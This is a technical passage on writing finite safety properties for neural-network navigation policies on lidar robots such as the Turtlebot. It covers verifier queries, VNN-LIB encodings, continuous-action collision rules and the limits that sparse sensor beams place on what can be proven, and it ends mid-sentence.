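# Writing finite safety properties for learned navigation policies with partial sensing and continuous actions

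## The robot, its policy and the form of a safety property

Mapless navigation is the task of driving a robot to a target without a map, using only the robot's current sensor readings and the target's direction and distance. A common approach is to train a neural network that converts each set of readings directly into a movement. The robot then reaches the target in most runs but occasionally hits something, and an engineer can't tell from the network's weights when that will happen. Formal verification can partly address this problem. The engineer writes a rule, for instance that the robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is close ahead. A program then either proves that the network satisfies the rule for every set of readings the rule covers, or finds a set for which it doesn't. How much safety the proof provides depends on how the rule is worded and how much of the surroundings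 the sensors detect.

### The Turtlebot and its network

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, worked with the Turtlebot 3, a research robot about 14 by 18 cm across and 19 cm tall. It carries a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The lidar can scan a full circle out to 3.5 m, but the team used only seven beams, spaced 30° apart from hard left to hard right and cut off at one metre. Each beam gives one number, the distance to the nearest surface in its direction. Two more numbers give the target's angle and distance relative to the robot. These nine numbers, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are the observation.

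The policy is the trained network that maps an observation to the next movement. Here it has two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a ReLU, the function $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative values with zero. The network outputs a score for each of three moves, and the robot makes the one with the highest score: forward 5 cm, or a 30° turn on the spot to the left or right. The policy has 483 adjustable numbers. Earlier work on the same task used 64 neurons per layer, but Amir and colleagues cut this to 16 because the smaller networks performed about as well and were quicker to verify.

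The three moves simplify the robot's interface, which takes two real numbers, a forward speed and a turning speed. A policy that outputs these speeds directly has continuous actions. For the seven-beam Turtlebot, this means replacing the network's three scores with two speeds and keeping the rest of its design. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies of this type for the later TurtleBot 4, with 15 beams about 13° apart, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and two outputs between −1 and 1. They considered continuous actions more realistic than a short list of moves. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained a continuous policy for a simulated TurtleBot3 with 20 lidar readings, and limited its hidden layers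 to 26 neurons each so that their verification method could handle the network.

The change of outputs matters a lot when writing rules, because the policy now chooses from infinitely many pairs of speeds instead of three actions. The action "forward" always moves the robot 5 cm, but the effect of a pair of speeds depends on how long the robot holds it, and driving while turning moves the robot along an arc.

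### Training, and what trial runs can show

Reinforcement learning finds the weights by trial and error. The robot, usually a simulated one, makes an observation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over thousands of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected total $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Amir and colleagues gave a reward of $3(d_{t-1}-d_t)-0.001$ at each step, where $d_t$ is the distance to the target, so the robot gained reward by getting closer and lost a little with every step. They added 1 for reaching the target and subtracted 1 for a collision. This reward penalizes collisions but doesn't rule them out. Discounting aside, crashing instead of arriving once in a thousand episodes lowers a policy's average reward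 by about 0.002, the same as taking two extra steps per episode.

Training reduces collisions on average but has little effect on rare ones. Trial runs can also miss rare collisions. If 500 test episodes pass without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% per episode at the 95% confidence level, and that bound applies only to episodes that resemble the test ones.

Corsi and colleagues showed the gap in practice, first with a simple grid game in which an agent with noisy position readings avoids obstacles. Each of 25 agents completed 500 episodes, roughly 120,000 actions, without a collision, yet formal verification still found inputs on which every one of them would drive into an obstacle. In mapless navigation, the policies collided in 1 to 2% of ordinary runs, but in 17 to 23% of runs that started near inputs the verification had flagged. Because those starting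 points were chosen as likely to cause collisions, the higher rates don't predict how often accidents would happen in service, but they do show that the ordinary runs had rarely reached the unsafe observations.

Averages can also mislead a comparison of two policies. He and colleagues measured the average cost of several constrained training methods, counting the steps spent too near an obstacle. They also checked how small sensor errors could alter the next movement. The method with the lowest average cost passed that check in 97.4% of states, while their proposed method, which had a higher average cost, passed in 99.1%. The difference is small and comes from five training runs per method.

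### What the observation leaves out

The nine numbers describe only part of the robot's situation. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out as a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$:

- $S$ is the set of states of the world. For the Turtlebot, a state includes the robot's position and heading, the target, and the place and shape of every obstacle.
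- $A$ is the set of actions: three moves, or all allowed pairs of speeds.
- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward.
- $\Omega$ is the set of observations, here the possible values of the nine numbers.
- $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

Kaelbling and colleagues assumed that these sets are finite, but distances and speeds are continuous, so the robot's model needs continuous sets. With a noise-free lidar, $O$ reduces to a function from states to observations, and partial observability means that this function maps some different states to the same observation.

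The Turtlebot's sensor readings can be the same in different surroundings. A wall 1.2 m ahead and an empty hall both produce the maximum reading. Half a metre out, neighbouring beams are about 26 cm apart, so a chair leg can stand between them without changing any of the seven readings. The sensors also detect nothing behind the robot.

A robot with a memory could reduce the ambiguity by combining earlier observations with the current one. The Turtlebot policy has no memory, so the same nine numbers produce the same movement wherever the robot is. Kaelbling and colleagues called this "hardly a promising approach" for a robot in look-alike corridors, partly because such policies tend to get stuck in loops. But the lack of memory makes verification easier. The current observation completely determines the output, so a rule about a single decision can ignore everything that happened before.

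### A property as a question with two answers

A requirement is a rule in ordinary words, such as "do not drive into an obstacle that the front beam has detected." A property is the same rule in a form that a program can check. It consists of a precondition $P$, a set of bounds that specifies which observations the property covers, and an unsafe output condition $Q$, which describes the outputs the policy must never produce for those observations.

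For the Turtlebot, $P$ could require that the front beam reads less than roughly 18 cm, the other six beams show room to turn, and the target is still some distance away. With three discrete moves, $Q$ is the condition that forward has the highest score, written $y_0 > y_1$ and $y_0 > y_2$, where $y_0$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the scores for forward, left and right. With continuous actions, $Q$ is a region in the plane of the two speeds. In the simplest case, this region contains every pair with a forward speed above zero.

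A verifier is a program that takes the network $N$ and the two conditions and settles whether

$$\exists x:\; P(x) \wedge Q(N(x)),$$

that is, whether some observation lies within the bounds and makes the network produce an unsafe output. The answer SAT (for "satisfiable") means that there is one, and the verifier returns it as a counterexample. UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds throughout the precondition. The good news is therefore the negative answer, which takes some getting used to. Many papers call $Q$ the negated postcondition for the same reason, and the sign is easy to get wrong. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define this condition as the set of unsafe outputs, yet in their lidar example they fill it with $\max(y_1,y_2) > y_0$, which is the outcome where the robot turns away.

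An invented network with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. Let $d$ be the front reading and $g$ the distance to the target, both between 0 and 1, and let the output $v$ be the forward speed, so that the robot advances whenever $v > 0$:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;5d+g-1),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;g-5d),\qquad v=h_1-h_2-0.5.$$

If the precondition is $0\le d\le 0.2$ and $0\le g\le 1$, and the unsafe output condition is $v>0$, the answer is SAT. At the corner where $d=0.2$ and $g=1$, we get $h_1=1$, $h_2=0$ and $v=0.5$, so the robot drives at the obstacle. One such point is enough for SAT, and here $(0.2,\,1)$ is the counterexample.

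With the tighter precondition $d\le 0.1$, testing individual points cannot settle the question, because finding no violation at some points proves nothing about the others. Bounding the speed over the whole region can. The sum $5d+g-1$ is at most $0.5+1-1=0.5$, so $h_1\le 0.5$. Since $h_2$ is never negative, $v\le 0.5-0-0.5=0$. The speed cannot be positive anywhere in the region, so the answer is UNSAT.

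With the limit at $d\le 0.12$, the same arithmetic gives $v\le 0.1$, which neither proves nor disproves the property. The bound is too loose because it combines the largest possible $h_1$ with the smallest possible $h_2$, and no single input produces both. Splitting the region at $g=0.8$ tightens it. Where $g\le 0.8$, $h_1$ is at most 0.4, so $v\le -0.1$. Where $g\ge 0.8$, $h_2$ is at least 0.2 and $h_1$ is at most 0.6, so again $v\le -0.1$ and the property holds throughout the region. ProVe, the verifier in the study by Corsi and colleagues, automates this bounding and splitting. The work grows quickly on the real Turtlebot network, since each of its 32 ReLUs can be on or off, which allows up to about 4.3 billion combinations. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

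### Finite rules, finite runs

The Turtlebot property above is finite because it consists of twenty inequalities, with a lower and an upper bound on each of the nine inputs and two inequalities on the outputs. It still covers infinitely many observations. Testing ten values per input would take a billion runs of the network and would show nothing for certain about the points in between.

The number of network calls is finite too. The rule about the front beam concerns one decision, so it needs one call. Amir and colleagues also wrote properties that span several calls. Finding a robot that turns right and then immediately back left takes two calls, and finding one that spins through a full circle in 30° steps takes twelve.

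For mapless navigation, Corsi and colleagues rely on "a set of finite properties", which gives a weaker guarantee than they get in their grid game. The grid agent's inputs include its position and the neighbouring obstacles, and every move has one known result. A limited list of properties therefore covers every possible collision, and an agent that satisfies the whole list cannot collide. For the robot, partial observability and continuous actions remove that clear link between an action and its consequence. Corsi and colleagues therefore aim to prove the robot's policy safe with regard to the listed requirements, and they say outright that they do not try to cover all collisions.

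Computer science has an older use of the idea, which separates two sorts of demand on a system that runs indefinitely. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treated a run as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma$. A demand $\varphi$ is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some identifiable point, after which nothing can put things right:

$$\sigma \not\models \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ge 0\;\;\forall \beta:\;\; \sigma_i\beta \not\models \varphi.$$

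Here $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run and $\beta$ is any continuation. "The robot never touches an obstacle" fits this definition because any run that violates it contains a first contact, and the states up to that contact are enough to show the violation.

"The robot eventually arrives" is not a safety property. A robot that has wandered for ten thousand steps may still arrive on the next one, so no finite recording can show a violation. Alpern and Schneider call this a liveness property, meaning that every finite run $\alpha$ has some continuation $\beta$ for which $\alpha\beta\models\varphi$. The continuation may be any sequence of states, including one that this robot could never produce. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "arrive without touching anything on the way" combines the safety property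 "touch nothing before arriving" with the liveness property "eventually arrive".

Adding a deadline makes arrival a safety property. If the robot must arrive within 300 steps, the first 300 steps show whether it did. The property is still hard to check for a robot without a map, because the answer depends on walls and obstacles that the observation leaves out. Amir and colleagues had this difficulty when they wanted to verify progress towards the target, and settled for the weaker property that the robot must not turn back and forth on the spot forever.

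Temporal logic, a notation for statements about runs, has an operator for each sort of demand: $\square$ for "always" and $\lozenge$ for "eventually", as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain. In this notation an UNSAT answer for a single-decision property establishes

$$\square\,\neg\big(P(x)\wedge Q(N(x))\big)$$

for every run in every arena, since it holds for any observation $x$ the network could receive. What an engineer wants is $\square\,\neg\text{COLLIDE}$, the formula that Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use for collision avoidance. The first formula is about numbers going into and out of a network, and the second is about a robot and a wall. Only the choice of bounds in $P$ and $Q$ connects them, and those bounds have to come from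 the robot's size, its sensors and the way it moves.

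## Turning "do not hit anything" into inequalities

For the seven-beam Turtlebot, Amir and colleagues split "do not hit anything" into three properties, one each for an obstacle straight ahead, 30° to the left, and 30° to the right. The numbers in these properties come from the robot's dimensions and step length. With continuous speeds, the step length is no longer fixed, so the inequalities have to relate the policy's outputs to the distances the sensors measure.

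### The forward-collision property, number by number

The forward-collision property covers every observation within these bounds:

| Input | Lower bound | Upper bound | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front beam | 0.135 | 0.185 | an obstacle is close ahead |
| Other six beams | 0.2 | 1 | the robot has room to turn |
| Angle to the target | 0 | 1 | the target may lie in any direction |
| Distance to the target | 0.2 | 1 | the robot has not arrived yet |

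The beams have a range of one metre, so a rescaled reading of 0.185 means 18.5 cm. As before, the output is unsafe if the forward action has the highest score.

The lidar sits at the centre of the robot, so every reading includes the distance from the centre to the edge of the robot's body. Amir and colleagues set the smallest possible reading at 13.5 cm. The corners of the 13.8 by 17.8 cm body are about 11.3 cm from its centre, so this leaves roughly 2 cm around them when the robot turns. The upper bound is one 5 cm step more, 18.5 cm, which Amir and colleagues describe as the shortest distance at which the robot can move forward and still avoid a collision from rotating. They add that if it drives forward from any closer, it collides within two steps at most. The 20 cm on the other beams leaves space for all three moves, and the 20 cm to the target excludes cases where a single step would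 finish the task.

The bounds that keep the other beams clear exclude cases where the robot is boxed in on every side. In those cases, a turn might scrape a wall and driving forward is no worse than the alternatives, so we would learn little about the policy from a violation. With the bounds, every counterexample is a case in which the robot could have turned safely but drove at the obstacle instead.

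Requiring clear beams, however, reduces what the property covers. If the robot squarely faces a flat wall and the front beam reads $d$, the beams 30° to either side read $d/\cos 30°$, or about $1.15d$, which reaches 20 cm only if $d$ is at least 17.3 cm. The property therefore covers a flat wall between 17.3 and 18.5 cm away but stops covering it when the robot gets closer. The left and right properties don't cover the closer wall either, because each allows only one beam below 20 cm. To cover the wall at closer range, an engineer could lower the side bounds to 13.5 cm, the room the robot needs for turning.

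The lower bound on the front beam is also questionable. It is correct only if smaller readings never occur, but the flat sides of the robot are only 7 to 9 cm from its centre, so an object could in principle get closer than 13.5 cm. If the sensor can report readings below the bound, an UNSAT answer doesn't cover them.

### When the step length is an output

The simplest way to adapt this property to continuous speeds is to keep a fixed threshold and assume the worst step. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example for a simplified robot. They assume a measured minimum distance of 7 cm at which the robot can still avoid an obstacle by turning away at full speed. The property then covers readings from 0 to 0.07 on the right, with the other directions free, and requires the robot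 to prefer turning left to turning right.

(A reader who goes from one paper to the other should check the labels. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli use SAT for a property that holds and UNSAT for one with a violation, the reverse of the convention here.)

A worst-case threshold is safe, but it also forbids harmless small steps. If the Turtlebot can move up to 10 cm in one step, its threshold rises from 18.5 to 23.5 cm, and the property forbids all forward movement below that distance. A robot 23 cm from a wall could not move forward even 1 cm, although doing so would leave it plenty of room.

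A rule that allows longer steps when there is more free space avoids this. In their study of shielding, Corsi and colleagues wrote one for Particle World, a simulated arena in which an agent has four distance sensors and moves left, right, up or down by a distance of its own choosing. It must not move towards an obstacle by more than the measured distance in that direction. The network has one output per direction, the agent follows the largest, and the step is that output times 0.055. If the outputs are 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 and 0, the agent moves up by $0.8\times 0.055=0.044$ units. With $x_0$ as the reading on the right and $y_0$ as the output for moving right, the unsafe output condition is

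$$y_0 \text{ is the largest output}\;\wedge\;0.055\,y_0 > x_0 .$$

They used the same idea for a robot with seven beams and two continuous outputs, a forward speed $y_0$ and a turning speed $y_1$. Five conditions describe the unsafe outputs:

| Obstacle | Unsafe if |
|---|---|
| Straight ahead | $x_3-0.17<0.015\,y_0$ |
| 30° to the left | $x_2-0.17<0.015\,y_0$ and $y_1<-0.15$ |
| 60° to the left | $x_1-0.17<0.015\,y_0$ and $y_1<-0.2$ |
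| 30° to the right | $x_4-0.17<0.015\,y_0$ and $y_1>0.15$ |
| 60° to the right | $x_5-0.17<0.015\,y_0$ and $y_1>0.2$ |

The constant 0.17 appears to allow for the robot's body plus a margin, and 0.015 converts the speed output into step length. At a front reading of 0.18, the free distance is 0.01, so $y_0$ may be at most $0.01/0.015\approx 0.67$. At 0.185, full speed ($y_0=1$) is just allowed, so the rule restricts speed only below that reading. At 0.17, the robot has to stop. Below 0.17, the left-hand side is negative and even standing still violates the rule, so either the robot must be able to reverse or the precondition must exclude such readings.

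The side conditions apply only when the robot also turns towards the obstacle. Driving straight ahead with an obstacle 30° to the left therefore satisfies all five rules, whatever the reading. The left-collision property of Amir and colleagues would count the same movement as a violation if the obstacle is within 18.5 cm. A step of at most 0.015 does less damage than one of 5 cm, but the five rules allow the robot to repeat it.

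### Comparing an output with an input

The verifier's question has changed. The new rule compares $y_0$ with $x_3$, so the unsafe output condition $Q(N(x))$ becomes $Q(x,N(x))$.

For some verifiers, it makes no difference that an inequality combines inputs and outputs. Amir and colleagues used Marabou, which is built around a simplex solver, a procedure for systems of linear inequalities. Every network input and output is a variable in the system, so $x_3-0.015\,y_0<0.17$ is one more linear inequality.

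Other tools calculate a range for each output and compare it with fixed numbers, which leaves no place for $x_3$. The engineer can get around this by adding an output to the network:

$$z = 0.015\,y_0 - x_3 + 0.17 .$$

The unsafe output condition is then $z>0$, which involves only an output. To make $x_3$ available at the end of the network, the engineer adds one neuron to each hidden layer to copy the reading forward with a weight of 1. Because the reading is never negative, the ReLU leaves it unchanged. This method is exact, but it requires verifying an altered network. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli object to similar manual changes for comparing two outputs because they also slow verification.

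How the tool bounds $z$ also matters, because splitting the region made up for loose bounds in the earlier two-input network but can fail here. For example, a hypothetical policy whose step is always 90% of the free distance $s=x_3-0.17$ never breaks the rule. If a tool bounds the step and the free distance separately, it cannot decide the piece that touches $s=0$, however narrow that piece is, because the largest step in it exceeds the smallest free distance. A tool that keeps the step as a formula in $s$ gets $z=0.9s-s=-0.1s$, which is never positive, and finishes at once.

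Researchers exchange such questions between tools in a common text format, VNN-LIB. Its current version, 2.0, came out in December 2025. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out its grammar, in which either side of a comparison may contain numbers, inputs, outputs, sums, differences and products. The rule for the front beam fits in one line, the last one here (the bounds on the other eight inputs are missing for brevity):

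```
(declare-network policy
  (declare-input X real [1,9])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))
(assert (and (>= X[0,3] 0.17) (<= X[0,3] 0.185)))
(assert (< (- X[0,3] 0.17) (* 0.015 Y[0,0])))
```

The word `real` means the verifier may calculate with exact real numbers. Roy and colleagues warn that such a proof may be unsound for the network as it runs on the robot, because the robot's computer rounds its numbers.

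Version 1.0 had the same comparisons and arithmetic but no formal grammar, and solvers implemented incompatible variants of it. A file that mixes inputs and outputs could therefore work in one tool and fail in another. Version 2.0 defines what such a file means, but a verifier need not support the whole language. The release notice by Daggitt (2025), *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, lists named subsets of the language and a command that outputs what a verifier supports. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects this information, and an engineer can search it for, say, a verifier that accepts polynomials. The move to version 2.0 is still under way. Roy and colleagues reported in May 2026 that several leading teams had committed to the new format, and the tutorial programme of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, covers both versions.

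Some verifiers also do not support queries that contain "or" (a disjunction). The robot breaks at least one of the five rules above if it meets any of the five conditions, so the full query is a disjunction. *Verifying a specification*, part of the manual for Vehicle, a language for writing higher-level properties, explains that one property often has to become many queries for this reason. Here the engineer would run five queries, and the robot satisfies all the rules only if every query returns UNSAT.

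### A robot that turns and then drives

The rules so far treat turning crudely, with a fixed cut-off such as 0.15. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi et al., 2024) derives its rules from the robot's movement. The simulated robot has 23 beams about 15° apart. At each step it turns by an angle $a_1$ (positive is right), then drives a distance $a_0$. Because the robot turns before it drives, each movement can have its own rule.

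A turn on the spot is dangerous if a corner of the robot hits something on the way round. Kim and colleagues give each beam $i$ a threshold $T_i$, calculated in advance from the robot's shape and its largest possible turn. If any reading $l_i$ is at or below its threshold, the robot may not turn right:

$$\big(\exists i:\; l_i\le T_i\big)\;\rightarrow\; a_1\le 0 .$$

A mirrored rule covers left turns. Kim and colleagues print the formula without brackets, but the brackets matter. If an engineer encodes it as "there is a beam for which $l_i\le T_i$ implies $a_1\le 0$", a single clear beam satisfies it, so the rule permits almost everything.

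They give no values for the thresholds, but the Turtlebot's dimensions show why each beam needs its own. Assume a body 17.8 cm wide, a lidar at its centre, 7 cm behind the front edge, and turns of up to 30°. When the robot turns right, its front left corner swings towards the front. The corner is 11.3 cm from the centre and crosses the beam 30° to the left, so that beam needs a threshold of 11.3 cm. The corner doesn't reach the front beam. The body extends at most 8.1 cm along that beam during the turn, so a threshold of 8.1 cm is enough there. With the thresholds set, the turning rule becomes an ordinary property for each beam, with precondition $l_i\le T_i$ and unsafe output condition $a_1>0$.

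Driving is harder to describe. Kim and colleagues measure each beam's angle $\theta_i$ clockwise from the robot's left, so straight ahead is 90°. After the robot turns by $a_1$, the same obstacle lies at the angle $\theta_i'=\theta_i-a_1$. Its position relative to the lidar is then $l_i\cos\theta_i'$ to the side and $l_i\sin\theta_i'$ ahead. The robot needs a strip of floor as wide as itself. An obstacle whose sideways distance is more than half the width $W$ is outside the strip and sets no limit. Otherwise the front edge, which starts a distance $H$ ahead of the lidar, has to stop before reaching it:

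$$l_i\,|\cos\theta_i'|\le \tfrac{W}{2}\;\;\rightarrow\;\; a_0+H< l_i\,|\sin\theta_i'| .$$

This must hold for every beam that points forward, and a similar rule with different signs and offsets covers reversing.

For a robot with $W=0.178$ m and $H=0.07$ m that drives without turning, the beam 30° to the left of the heading has $\theta=60°$. If this beam reads 0.20 m, the obstacle is $0.20\times\cos 60°=0.100$ m to the side, which is more than half the robot's width (0.089 m), so it sets no limit. If the beam reads 0.17 m, the obstacle is only 0.085 m to the side and is in the way. It is $0.17\times\sin 60°=0.147$ m ahead, so the robot may drive at most about $0.147-0.07=0.077$ m.

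That agrees with the discrete version. One 5 cm step towards this obstacle is still possible, but a second causes a collision, which matches the "at most two steps" given by Amir and colleagues.

A small turn can change which obstacles limit the drive. If the robot turns 10° to the left before driving, the obstacle at 0.20 m falls inside the strip and limits the drive to about 0.118 m. A left turn of less than 4° is enough to bring that obstacle into the strip. If the robot turns 10° to the right instead, even the obstacle at 0.17 m is outside the strip.

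The limit also changes abruptly with the reading. With no turn, a reading of 0.178 m on this beam limits the drive to 0.084 m, but a slightly larger reading sets no limit. Sensor errors of a few millimetres can therefore disable the rule, so it is wise to enter a width somewhat larger than the robot's actual width.

The formula also assumes that the robot turns first and then drives. A Turtlebot that receives its turning and forward speeds at the same time follows an arc. For a 30° turn and a 0.077 m drive, the arc ends about 2 cm from the position the formula predicts. The rule then needs either a margin of that size or a new derivation for arcs.

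### Getting rid of the sine and cosine

To check a trained policy against the driving rule, the verifier searches for an observation where an obstacle is in the strip and the robot drives too far. $a_0$ and $a_1$ are now outputs of the network. The inequality multiplies a sensor reading by the sine or cosine of an output, so it is nonlinear and a solver for linear inequalities can't handle it. VNN-LIB 2.0 also has no sine or cosine function.

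The problem arises only when we check the inequality for all observations at once. While the robot runs, the sensor readings and the proposed action are known numbers, so a program such as a shield can compute both sides directly.

One way round it is to remove the angle from the rule. A circle of radius 11.3 cm around the lidar contains the whole robot in any orientation. If the robot drives a distance $a_0$, no part of this circle can reach an obstacle that is more than $a_0+0.113$ away, whatever the direction. The rule

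$$a_0+0.113<l_i \quad\text{for every beam } i$$

is linear and also holds for arcs. It is stricter than necessary. The obstacle at 0.17 m now limits the drive to 0.057 m, and the one at 0.20 m, which used to set no limit, allows 0.087 m. In a corridor 24 cm wide the robot fits with 3 cm to spare on each side, yet its sideways beams read 0.12 m, so it may advance only 7 mm at a time.

Splitting the turn into intervals loses less. Suppose the engineer considers only left turns between 0 and 10°. For the beam at 60°, the angle $\theta'$ is then between 60° and 70°, where the cosine is at least 0.342 and the sine at least 0.866. Putting these smallest values into the rule makes it as strict as any turn in the interval could require:

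$$0.342\,l_i\le 0.089\;\;\rightarrow\;\; a_0+0.07<0.866\,l_i .$$

Only constants now multiply the reading, so the rule is linear. At a reading of 0.20 m, it allows 0.103 m, compared with 0.118 m under the exact rule for a 10° turn. Six such intervals cover turns of up to 30° in either direction, so a robot with seven beams needs at most 42 queries. If all are UNSAT, the policy also satisfies the original rule. A SAT answer may be a false alarm caused by the rounding, but the engineer can check the counterexample against the exact formula. Narrower intervals produce fewer false alarms but require more queries.

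An engineer with a verifier for nonlinear arithmetic can stay closer to the original. Kim and colleagues state their requirements in nonlinear real arithmetic, which allows multiplication of variables but, like VNN-LIB, contains no sine or cosine. Polynomials can stand in for them. The standard identities reduce $\sin(\theta_i-a_1)$ and $\cos(\theta_i-a_1)$ to the sine and cosine of $a_1$ alone, since the beam's own angle is a constant. With $a_1$ in radians,

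$$\cos a_1\approx 1-\tfrac{a_1^2}{2},\qquad \sin a_1\approx a_1-\tfrac{a_1^3}{6}.$$

For turns of up to 30°, the resulting error in the position of an obstacle 20 cm away is less than a millimetre, so a small margin can cover it. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express the result with products alone. However, a verifier may not support such polynomials, or may take too long to check them.

### Choices that change the meaning of the answer

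Two engineers can start from the same inequality and prove different things, depending on details that are easy to overlook.

The inequalities must use the same units as the policy's observations. If the policy received lidar readings rescaled over the sensor's full 3.5 m range, 18.5 cm would correspond to 0.053, and an engineer who copied 0.185 would be writing a rule about obstacles 65 cm away. Angles can be rescaled too. In the discrete robot's observation, a 30° turn changes the target's angle by $1/12$. Rules that compare an output with an input also need both sides in the same unit, so they use conversion factors such as 0.015.

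A slack margin has a larger effect. Amir and colleagues counted a case only if the score for forward exceeded every other score by a minimum amount. They did this because they wanted to compare three training algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, whose scores have very different ranges. For each algorithm, they recorded the gap between the best and second-best scores in about 4,000 decisions and chose a margin larger than 75% of those gaps. The margins were 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO.

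Counting a violation only when the forward action wins by more than a set margin is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it gives a weak safety guarantee. The winning action led by less than the margin in three quarters of the sampled decisions, so a policy can drive at an obstacle with a typical gap and the verifier can still return UNSAT. Proving that the robot never chooses forward requires a margin of zero, or a negative margin if near misses should also count as violations. With continuous actions, the engineer can express the margin as a distance. For example, changing the driving rule to $a_0+H+0.01<l_i|\sin\theta_i'|$ keeps the robot at least 1 cm from anything it has detected in its path.

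Clipping can produce errors in both directions. A network may output a forward speed of 1.4 although the motors accept only values between −1 and 1, and the robot's software then cuts it down to 1. If the verifier checks the raw output, it may report a collision at a speed the robot can't reach. It can also miss a real violation. Suppose the robot can reverse and the front beam reads 0.153. The rule for obstacles ahead then demands $y_0\le -1.13$. A raw output of −1.3 satisfies it, but the robot backs away at −1, which isn't enough. The remedy is to make the clipping part of the network, which two extra ReLUs do exactly:

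$$\text{clip}(y)=-1+\max(0,\,y+1)-\max(0,\,y-1).$$

The last choice concerns policies that act at random. For continuous actions, PPO usually trains a network to output the mean of a normal distribution for each speed, then draws the actual speed from that distribution. Many engineers use the mean after training, so the robot executes the output that was verified. If the robot keeps sampling, a proof about the mean doesn't cover the other speeds it may draw. When the mean step is 5 mm below the limit and the standard deviation is also 5 mm, about 16% of draws exceed the limit. Adding three standard deviations to $a_0$ in the inequality reduces this to about 0.1%. It can't reach zero unless the software also cuts off extreme draws, because a normal distribution has no upper bound.

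Discrete policies have the same problem. Amir and colleagues trained their Reinforce and PPO policies to choose actions randomly, then treated them as deterministic, always taking the highest-scoring action. They point out that for a policy that samples, their method shows only that a violation is possible, not how likely it is. Sampling also affects an UNSAT answer, because under a softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, a forward score one point below the highest still gives forward 37% of the highest-scoring action's probability.

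Even with these details right, the engineer still has to think of the rules. Kim and colleagues list writing reasonable requirements that can all be satisfied together as one of the main obstacles to using their method. A long list of rules can still be incomplete. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli estimated a collision rate of 0.56% in a set of safety-critical situations for an aircraft collision-avoidance network that satisfied all 15 of the standard properties for that system. Engineers can also collect rules automatically from collisions during training. This takes less knowledge of the robot's geometry than writing rules by hand, but it yields rules only for the kinds of situation in which the robot has crashed.

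## What a property over sensor readings can and cannot imply

Even a complete list of rules leaves some collisions possible, because the rules can refer only to what the lidar beams measure. Corsi and colleagues admit in an appendix to their study of shielding that an obstacle may stand between two beams, so a policy that meets every requirement can still hit something. The angle between the beams determines how large such an obstacle can be.

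### The gap between two beams

Suppose a round post stands midway between two neighbouring beams that are an angle $\Delta$ apart, with its centre at distance $r$ from the lidar. The centre lies $r\sin(\Delta/2)$ from each beam, so both beams miss the post if its diameter is less than

$$2r\sin(\Delta/2).$$

| Distance $r$ | Gap with beams 30° apart | Gap with beams 15° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.185 m | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
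| 0.5 m | 0.26 m | 0.13 m |
| 1 m | 0.52 m | 0.26 m |

With beams 30° apart, an obstacle as wide as the Turtlebot (0.178 m) fits between two adjacent beams at any distance beyond 0.34 m. With beams about 15° apart, the spacing Kim and colleagues used, it fits at any distance beyond 0.68 m.

The gap between beams narrows as the robot approaches, so a beam eventually hits any wide obstacle, but it may never hit a thin one. For example, suppose a chair leg is 3 cm across and its centre is 2.5 cm to the right of the robot's centre line. The front beam misses the leg by 1 cm. When the robot's front edge touches the leg, the leg's centre is 8.5 cm ahead of the lidar and 2.1 cm from the beam 30° to the right. That distance is more than the leg's radius, so the robot drives into the leg without any beam having touched it. If the beams were 15° apart, the beam 15° to the right would hit the leg when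 the robot was still about 6.6 cm from contact.

Turning on the spot doesn't help the discrete Turtlebot find a leg that stands between two beams. Amir and colleagues made the turning angle equal to the angle between beams, which simplifies proofs over several steps. So after a 30° turn, the beams point along the same lines as before, apart from one new line at the edge, and the leg is still between two beams. The left- and right-collision properties don't help either, since they apply only when a side beam has hit the obstacle.

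Corsi and colleagues attribute the problem to the robot's greater freedom of movement. Their Particle World agent moves only along its four beams, but a mapless robot can also drive between its beams. Even when the robot follows its front beam exactly, its body sweeps a strip 17.8 cm wide, but the beam measures only a single line.

The obvious remedy is to add beams, as Kim and colleagues suggest for the few collisions that remained under their shield. Detecting the 3 cm chair leg wherever its centre is 18.5 cm from the lidar requires 21 beams across the front half-circle instead of seven, and detecting a hanging cable 3 mm thick requires 195. Each beam adds an input to the network, which makes verification harder, and beams in a single horizontal plane still miss a low step or a table top.

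### Different surroundings, one observation

The chair leg is an instance of a general limit. Let $S(o)$ be the set of all states of the world that produce the observation $o$, and let $C(s)$ be the set of actions that lead to a collision in state $s$. A deterministic policy $\pi$ without memory takes the same action $\pi(o)$ in every state in $S(o)$. It avoids a collision in all of them only if

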